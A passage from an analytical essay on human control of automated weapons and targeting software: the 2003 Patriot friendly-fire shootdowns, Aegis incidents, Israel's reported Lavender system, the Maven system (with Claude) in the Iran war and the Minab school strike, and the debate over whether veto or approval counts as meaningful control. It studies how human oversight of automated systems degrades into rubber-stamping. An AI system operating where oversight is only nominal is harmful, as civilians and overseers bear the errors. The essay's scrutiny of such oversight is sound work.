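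The inquiry lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was operating in isolation from its headquarters, not that it fired automatically. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The isolation may also be why they had no Mode 1 codes.

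A minute is longer than the 40-second check in the worked example, but the crew had little to check the label against. Their best option would have been to wait, because the inquiry found that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. They faced the same dilemma as Dekker and Woods's air traffic controllers, but waiting could have killed them if the label had been correct.

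In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) uses the case to argue that accidents in complex systems often come from interactions between parts, and can happen even when no part has failed. The Tornado's IFF did fail, but the Patriot's software worked as programmed and the crew followed their rules. The US investigation found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A crew can evidently follow every procedure for approving an attack and still have no good way to tell whether the machine's classification is right.

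### Which mode the Tornado battery was in

The Ministry of Defence summary does not specify the engagement mode, but it does say that the crew launched the missile and that delaying would probably have saved the aircraft. This is consistent with a mode in which the crew had to approve the launch, because in a veto mode the system would have fired by itself if they had delayed.

Kahn and colleagues also write that in some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. They don't say which incidents. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft only twice in that war, and Hawley reports that the batteries involved in the F/A-18 incident were in automatic mode, so only the Tornado incident could fit their description.

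There is also some evidence for a veto. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders adopted procedures that let the system "remain in automatic engagement mode", which implies that batteries were already using it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, calls the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". But both sources describe general practice rather than what this battery was doing.

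The accounts would be compatible if the automatic setting applied only to ballistic missiles and the crew still decided whether to fire on anti-radiation missiles. Hawley's term for the setting in the F/A-18 case, "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", may reflect such a division. The crew that shot down the Tornado was therefore more likely operating in consent mode, but the published inquiry does not establish which mode was in use.

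### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before the system fired again. According to Hawley, they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". In effect, they had added an approval step to a veto system, but the command that gave the approval sounded like routine preparation.

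On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was the missile's target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

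Hawley gives a different account, in which the officer in charge at the command centre, the tactical director, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired.

According to the official findings quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status". That wording is close to Hawley's because it describes a change in the battery's readiness. But according to the same findings, the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. The accounts therefore agree on the order's effect but not on its purpose.

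If Hawley is right, this was a veto system, and the director didn't realise that the order would start an attack, a more basic mistake than failing to cancel in time. Ruff and Calhoun suspected a similar confusion in their drone experiments when software automated one step much more than another. In the Patriot case, people controlled the launchers' readiness and the software controlled the firing.

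Hawley and Central Command also differ on what the radars detected. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false missile track, and that the software had not mistaken the aircraft for a missile. In this account, the interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead. If so, the second battery's report may have been much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have produced false tracks on both radars.

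According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and the reprimand unwarranted. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was justified. The board was in effect blaming the director for failing to veto an attack in its last seconds, although by Hawley's account the director had not meant to start it.

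### Thousands of friendly flights for each missile

During the war, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. About 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, and the board estimates that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

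Patriots made only 11 engagements in the whole war, and two of them (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The system looks very accurate when the shootdowns are measured against sorties (one for every 20,500), but the 18% figure matters more to an operator who sees a hostile symbol and has to decide whether to believe it. That figure is based on very few cases, but it is well above the 5% error rate in the worked example.

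All nine real targets were ballistic missiles. The only time a Patriot fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, it hit the Tornado. The system's success against ballistic missiles gave crews little reason to trust the software when it classified a target as an anti-radiation missile.

Bode and Watts describe a third incident, on 25 March, in which a Patriot battery's radar locked onto a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy system and attacked it. Nobody was hurt.

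### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how crews could be alert at the right moment during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who wasn't surprised by the shootdowns. He had warned in a 1992 paper of the problems automation would cause in air defence, but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training to be more cautious.

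Hawley mainly criticizes the Army for treating automation as a substitute for skill. After the 1991 war, it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Bode and Watts quote Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, as saying that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision in the Tornado case. Training consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills". Crews who know only the drills can't respond to situations the drills don't cover, so they are as brittle as the software they supervise. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

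*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an updated version of the 1992 paper, explains why supervising is harder than it looks. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little is happening on it. Operators who no longer do the work themselves gradually lose the skills they would need to take over. To spot a mistake, they also need to know what correct behaviour looks like, which takes more expertise than following the machine. Simulators help, but their designers can't include faults they haven't anticipated.

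They also raise a problem that gets worse with time. The first people to supervise an automated system have often done the job by hand and can draw on that experience, but their successors have only supervised. Hawley, for example, served as an air defence officer on older, less automated missile systems before he worked on the Patriot.

Hawley's account is persuasive because the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about trust and training. However, he was arguing for a position he had held since 1992. Better training would have helped the two crews in different ways. An expert tactical director would probably have known that readying a launcher in automatic mode would fire it. An expert crew in the Tornado case might have been suspicious enough to wait, but would still have had no codes, no reply from the aircraft and no direct line to headquarters.

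### The Navy's approach with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system for warships, which can do almost the same things. Each system can leave identification to the crew or do it automatically, and can either propose targets for the crew to engage or fire by itself unless someone stops it. But the Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy has several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training also warns that the equipment may be wrong. For example, a 1991 manual tells officers that a missing IFF reply could be due to a fault.

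This seems a better way to catch a mistaken label, but the same manual requires the crew to assume the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A Navy crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado too.

The Navy's record shows that more human involvement doesn't prevent such accidents. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew would have done better to trust the ship's Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues report that it correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

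In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, because it was mistaken for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation held the cruiser's captain responsible for the decision to shoot and found the decision wrong given all the information available to him.

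The circumstances were similar to those of 2003. The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that it wasn't working. The data link that should have shown them where friendly aircraft were had also been unreliable. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that day's air operations. Some calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

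These cases suggest that requiring a person to decide helps little if that person has bad information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the Gettysburg's captain both decided to fire without a working IFF reply or a reliable picture of friendly aircraft. The cases cannot show which service has the better approach, because nobody has published error rates for comparable conditions.

### Did air defence set a low standard?

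Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems and studied several accidents in detail, including the Patriot shootdowns. They argue that as armed forces automated one task after another, operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, a role that is small but extremely difficult. When a Patriot is in automatic mode, the operator can only veto, and has a few seconds to do so. At least 89 armed forces use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts believe their everyday practice has made such a limited role seem normal, although no government ever announced that it was enough human control.

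They say an operator needs three things for meaningful control, which are an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, an understanding of the situation, and the ability to question the machine's choice. They want these requirements written into international law. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of them, since they had been taught to trust the software, could not see the wider airspace and had no independent way to check the system's classification.

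Another of their cases shows that a rule requiring a superior's approval may fail too. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iranian officials said the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, tried to contact superiors for authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado, it is unclear which mode the system was in.

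Bode and Watts chose their cases because something had gone wrong. Such cases are useful for learning how supervision fails, but they can't show how often it fails or how often operators quietly stopped a bad engagement. It's also debatable whether armed forces accepted the standard of 2003, since the US military restricted the Patriot's use soon afterwards. Bode and Watts acknowledge such changes but see them as tactical adjustments that didn't alter the trend towards more automation. Their argument is probably strongest on the gap between official language and practice, and here Hawley agrees with them, although he is much more favourable to automated air defence. He writes that US rules required "positive human control" without clearly defining it, and that officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

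### When there is no time to approve

Defenders of the veto usually argue that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for anything else. Hawley accepts this for large attacks, when many missiles arrive at once and a crew approving each shot could be overwhelmed. He also warns against operators who trust the system too little and interfere when they shouldn't. The Defense Science Board, despite its criticisms, likewise says that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic design. When a battery is defending a city, each correct shot lost because the crew had to approve it would let a missile through.

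After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force briefly imposed strict consent. Patriot units could not fire, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers specifically authorised the shot. Hawley thinks getting authorisation was often too slow for ballistic missiles and effectively took the Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the delay would have done.

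But the need for speed does not always justify giving operators only a veto. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, and with more time the label would probably have been corrected. The automatic design was meant for heavy attack, but the war involved only nine missile engagements in about 30 days. A commander could keep automatic mode for large missile attacks and require approval at other times, or require approval for engaging aircraft and anti-radiation missiles. Some proposals for regulating autonomous weapons similarly allow a veto for certain defensive systems.

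Such a division is weak because the label determines how much human control applies. Requiring approval for every target except ballistic missiles would not have protected the F/A-18, since the software had labelled that track a ballistic missile. When a wrong label can switch the system from consent to veto, the operator has the least time to stop the resulting mistake. Commanders would need other limits, such as enabling automatic mode only when intelligence points to an attack and keeping friendly aircraft out of the area the system covers.

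### What changed afterwards

The British inquiry led to changes on the aircraft's side. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The inquiry also called for closer coordination of airspace use. ZG710 had followed the published procedures for returning to base, but those procedures did not account for the Patriot batteries' positions.

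Problems with IFF were not new. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's director of operational testing, made a similar complaint in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Tests as far back as the early 1990s had found communications problems in telling friend from foe, and Coyle said that fixing them "clearly was not a priority".

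The board also recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the Patriot's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that better identified and classified objects. The radios address the isolation that contributed to the Tornado's loss, at least at battalion level.

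According to Hawley, the most important change was that the Army accepted the system could be wrong. The Army added oversight to the decision to fire. Trainees now practise responding to incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about its classifications. As of 2017, the Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. But the Army had not made training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews kept making the same kinds of mistake.

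## Human approval at high volume: Lavender in Gaza and Maven in Iran

The Patriot crews judged one radar track at a time, and believed it might be about to kill them. Officers who choose bombing targets usually work from lists, and a person or building left off today's list can be added tomorrow. The arithmetic of the worked example therefore favours consent mode for these decisions. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran both say that people approve every target, so both campaigns nominally ran in consent mode. They test whether approval still means much when software supplies targets far faster than staff used to find them.

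### How Lavender marked people

Most of what the public knows about Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The magazine interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts.

The officers said that in Israel's earlier wars, the only people the army bombed in their homes were senior commanders. An officer first had to cross-check the evidence about the person's role and find out where they lived and when they were there. This was feasible for a list of a few dozen names. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever their rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were.

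Lavender was meant to find militants. It learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data, looked for them in most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the list held 37,000 names, but this number changed with the threshold and is not a count of people attacked. A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The officer then marked the house for bombing.

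The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had argued for a machine of this kind in a book published under a pen name in 2021. The book describes people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. It proposes using software that could produce "tens of thousands of targets" while people still decide whether to attack each one. But if software speeds up only the search for targets, the people who approve them have far more to review.

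### Twenty seconds per target

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and handled dozens a day. B. checked only that the target was a man, usually by listening to a voice. Because the military wings have no women, a woman's voice meant the machine had probably made a mistake.

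B. described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer used the term "rubber stamp". B. said that the checks were more thorough at first and that staff reduced them once the system was mostly accurate.

Twenty seconds is about as long as the hurried check in the worked example, but this check could catch only one kind of error, a woman marked as a target. A voice is independent evidence, and it would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not to his son, his brother or a stranger. B. said that such handovers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The program also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and the check could not catch these errors when the person was a man.

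At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names wrongly includes 3,700 people. The sample was large enough to measure the rate to within about three percentage points. A bigger worry is that it measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a vague category. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data counted civil defence workers as operatives. The army also changed the score threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, and that a broader definition brought in more police and civil defence staff. The true error rate was probably above 10% on those days, and an officer checking targets by listening to voices could not have noticed.

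Some approvals covered many targets. One officer described adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a single day, without asking anyone, because the number of attacks had fallen. Strikes could come long after approval, and sometimes a bomb hit a house when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

Permission to bomb also depended on how many civilians were expected to die. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Anyone applying that limit did not have to ask whether killing that particular person justified those deaths.

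Some officers defended the system. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought only senior commanders were worth an officer's time, and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error for the rest. By the reasoning of the worked example, if the error rate is 10%, attacking unchecked targets is justified only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as missing a junior militant. Counting the families in the houses would make the attacks harder to justify. The army was also waiting for the targets to go home, which should have left time for a longer check than an incoming missile allows.

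### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of this in a statement to The Guardian, with which +972 had shared the officers' accounts. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it is not a list of operatives whom the army may attack.

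The statement also says that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the IDF's directives. Under IDF procedures, each target's military value and the expected harm to civilians must be assessed individually, and commanders make the judgement on the information they have before the strike. The IDF also rejects the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. If its analysts worked as the statement describes, they had the independent evidence needed for a meaningful check.

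The two accounts contradict each other on whether software estimated who was a militant. A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, which +972 obtained, gives the officers' account some support. The speaker described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that staff rank the results and set a threshold. The speaker also stressed that people make the final decisions.

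Both accounts of the review could be partly true, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) compares the two accounts and finds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The officers' accounts of the timing aren't fully consistent either. The army reportedly approved the use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said the tracking programs came to include everyone on Lavender's list a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many people died after a 20-second check.

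The IDF could settle much of the dispute by publishing how often its analysts rejected people the software had marked. If about a tenth of the list was wrong, analysts who examined each name independently and effectively should have rejected about one in ten.

### Maven's place in the American targeting process

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data and displays it to commanders. While the United States was planning its attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said Maven also helped choose the weapons.

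Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked the targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets.

People remained responsible for several steps. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each entry has a reference number and an agency that is supposed to keep it up to date. Targets go through nomination and legal review, then to a commander, usually a three-star officer, for approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

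US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, put this at ten times what the US military could manage before Maven. The total reached 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

Planners had prepared the lists in advance, however, so nobody had to approve a target every 86 seconds. The IDF says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The Post reports that planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and that some older targets may not have been vetted again.

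### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media have reported higher figures, up to 182.

The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Satellite images reviewed by the New York Times showed that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The school had since gained three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it a military target. According to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, Central Command officers created the coordinates from this data, and investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked it.

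An analyst raised concerns about the site as early as 2019, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026). According to another letter, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the analyst's remark that the building was a school reportedly went into a digital tool that was not connected to the database officers use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database. Both letters rely on press reports.

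The approvers may also have had a direct warning. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. Schiff's letter points out that the administration had spent weeks planning that war. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

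An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April 2026. In July, Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings, and according to O'Connor, it still had not released them in late November. The details therefore come mainly from anonymous officials, though public satellite images and a public video of a Tomahawk support their account.

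### What is known about the software's part

It is well established that American forces used Maven to find and rank targets in this campaign. Strong but preliminary evidence also indicates that outdated data led to the strike on the school. No public evidence shows that Maven proposed the school as a target, or that Claude handled its file.

Investigators considered whether new technology had caused the error, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. A former senior defence official told the Post that they would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for war with Iran for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign to the same effect. O'Connor, by contrast, mentions reports that name over-reliance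 on AI as one cause, but does not say what anyone relied on it for.

The software could have contributed without making a mistake itself. Maven may have added a rank and precise coordinates to the old entry, making a label from before 2016 look like a recent assessment. It may also have moved targets through the system faster than people could verify them. One person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the analysts at Central Command. Both possibilities are speculation until the Pentagon publishes its findings.

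Lawfare considers whether AI was involved a distraction from the military's "deeply flawed" process for selecting targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also looks beyond the software's error rate to how armed forces build it into work that depends on incomplete or outdated data. This wider view seems to fit the Minab case better than "humans, not AI" does, because people keep the records, software may sort them, and other people approve the result.

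### Why the final approver cannot see an earlier mistake

Suppose a commander receives a file on the building in Minab with a label, coordinates, a priority and a legal justification. If all four rest on one database entry, they amount to a single piece of evidence. The file looks the same whether the entry is right or ten years out of date, so in signal detection theory the commander's sensitivity to this error is zero. The commander would catch no more such errors by reading the file for an hour than by reading it for 20 seconds.

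A legal review of the same file has the same weakness. If the file wrongly describes the building as part of a naval base, a lawyer can approve every step of the argument for attacking it without discovering the error.

Adding reviewers doesn't help catch errors in a file they all rely on. Three people who each caught 80% of errors would together let through fewer than one in a hundred, but only if they caught errors independently. If they all read a file built on the same bad entry, they would all miss it, and each might take the others' approval as confirmation. Something like this happened in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to The New York Times, the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

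For Minab, a public map might have been enough to expose the error, since the Post found that Google Earth shows a play area there as early as 2017. The reported warnings that the data was old would also have helped. Such a warning does not show that a label is wrong, but it identifies which entries to check against a new image. If Cohen's sources are right, the commanders did not check, even though they were better placed to catch the error than an approver who sees only a file with no visible problems.

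Witnesses raised a similar concern with members of Congress at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes are bound to happen. His argument fits the officers' accounts of Lavender. It fits Minab less well, because more time helps only if reviewers use it to examine new information, and the Minab entry had been wrong for about a decade despite several reviews.

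### The case for faster targeting

Cooper argues that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or days, which lets commanders decide faster than the enemy can react. Two people familiar with Maven told the Post that its speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back. A missile launcher that takes a day to find will probably have moved before it can be destroyed, so it can still be fired. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) identifies significant risks but concludes that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal.

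Software also reduces the number of staff needed, though how much depends on how carefully people check its output. The table is based on the assumption that each reviewer works an eight-hour shift and is busy for 70% of it.

| Review time per target | Reviewers for 1,000 targets in one day | Shifts for Lavender's 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 37 |
| 5 minutes | 15 | 551 |
| 1 hour | 179 | 6,607 |

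At 20 seconds per check, one person could approve all 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war. Spending an hour on each would take 179 people. Finding that many in a day would be hard, although The New York Times reports that the two main intelligence agencies involved have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at each of the military's commands. But much of the target list existed before the war. If the planners had known all 1,000 targets a month ahead, six people could have spent an hour on each. A shortage of staff is therefore a good reason for quick checks on targets that move, but a poor one for quick checks on a building that has stood in the same place for years.

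The best argument for the software is that people make terrible mistakes without it, as in the Belgrade bombing. Just Security cites another case, in Kabul in August 2021, when an American drone killed an aid worker who had been loading water jugs into a car, along with nine other civilians, seven of them children. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate by combining more intelligence about each target. But it found no sign that the IDF had a process for correcting its model while using it.

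Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up that kind of error if it only copies the way armed forces already work. Opinio Juris argues that Lavender's 10% error rate alone cannot be compared with a careful analyst's, because people and software produce the result together and Lavender also changed how carefully the analysts worked.

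### Changes since Minab

In March 2026 the Pentagon was replacing the software's language model, Claude, with rival models after a dispute with Anthropic, which forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A new model will not correct the database it reads from. The Defense Intelligence Agency is late in moving from its old target database, MIDB, to a newer one, MARS, according to The Decoder.

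Some targeting experts hope that connected databases and more AI will prevent errors like the one at Minab. Under one proposal, software would compare each database entry with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since moved in this direction with an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.

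Automatic cross-checking is probably the most useful job for AI in this process. Analysts will never recheck thousands of old entries every week, but software can, and it could find a playground on a supposed naval base. It would also give the approver evidence from outside the target file. But commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, and they could bypass these too. A stricter system would block approval of any flagged target until someone had examined a recent image of it. This would lose some of the speed that armed forces buy the software for, and Lewis says that they rarely ask for features that protect civilians.

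Lewis cares more about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than whether a person or a machine makes the decision, because an armed force that doesn't check cannot tell if its tools are making things better or worse. After a notable strike, American analysts almost always review all the relevant intelligence in detail. Cohen's sources said that by early July, more than four months after the missile hit the school, nobody had ordered such a review. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

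## The argument over whether a veto is meaningful human control

Officially, people approved every target in Gaza and Iran, but they seem to have checked very little before some of those approvals. A veto requires even less of the operator. Critics conclude that a veto cannot be meaningful human control, but several of their reasons also apply to approval.

### Five levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scholars who want limits on robotic weapons. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed classifying weapons by how people supervise them instead of by how autonomous they are. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, then gave delegates at the UN talks a verdict on each of five levels:

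| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
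| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks by itself | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects both level 3, which is consent mode, and level 4, which is veto mode. His scheme therefore does not support adding an approval button as a way to fix a veto system.

The reasons come mostly from psychology. People can reason quickly and automatically, as when riding a bicycle, or slowly and deliberately, as when making a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or a deadline easily disrupts it. People who reason quickly tend to ignore ambiguity, read intentions into what they see, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. They might mistake rakes for rifles when they see men loading them onto a truck, or assume a man with a gun is an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. Sharkey thinks a short veto window pushes operators into quick reasoning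 and gives them no chance to doubt what they see.

Another objection is legal, because a veto lets an attack go ahead when there is doubt. The law of armed conflict contains presumptions that protect civilians, such as the rule that attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

Sharkey's evidence is stronger against approval than against the veto. In an experiment by Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles, operators who approved the computer's recommendations were significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. The example against the veto is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was probably deciding whether to fire, which would make it a case of approval. The drone simulations that compared the two modes directly found no consistent difference between them. The legal objection is therefore the better reason to rank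 a veto below approval, because it does not depend on how operators perform.

The list of targets at level 2 is less of a safeguard than it sounds. Sharkey warns that operators may accept whatever is at the top of a ranked list, and Maven ranked its targets. A commander who works down such a list only formally chooses among the targets.

Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful control. The operator or commander needs full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned, active mental involvement, enough time to deliberate, and a quick way to abort. A veto guarantees only the last of these. But a veto window doesn't have to be short. Ten minutes to stop an attack on a single building would allow more deliberation than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer spent approving each name. Much of the case against level 4 depends on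 the window being short, and it applies to short approvals too.

### The argument in premises

The case against the veto can be reduced to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person has meaningful control over an attack only if they judge its target.
2. An operator's silence is no evidence that they judged the target.
3. An unused veto is silence.
4. Therefore, an unused veto does not show that anyone had meaningful control.

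The conclusion follows, but it concerns only what can be proved. An operator who studied the target and decided to let the attack proceed had control, even if the log cannot show it. To conclude that a veto gives people no control, a critic must also show that operators often fail to study the target. Whether they do depends on their workload, their training and how long they have to veto.

### Must someone judge every target?

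Roff and Moyes (2021) point out that people who agree on meaningful human control may disagree about what humans should control. Some apply the phrase to the technology and others to the wider situation in which someone uses it. Article 36 asks for control over individual attacks, but one attack may have many targets.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of missiles fired together at a line of tanks. The missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Nobody decides which missile hits which tank, but a person has identified the whole line and ordered its destruction. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as the highest level of human control, and it would be odd to demand a separate decision for each tank.

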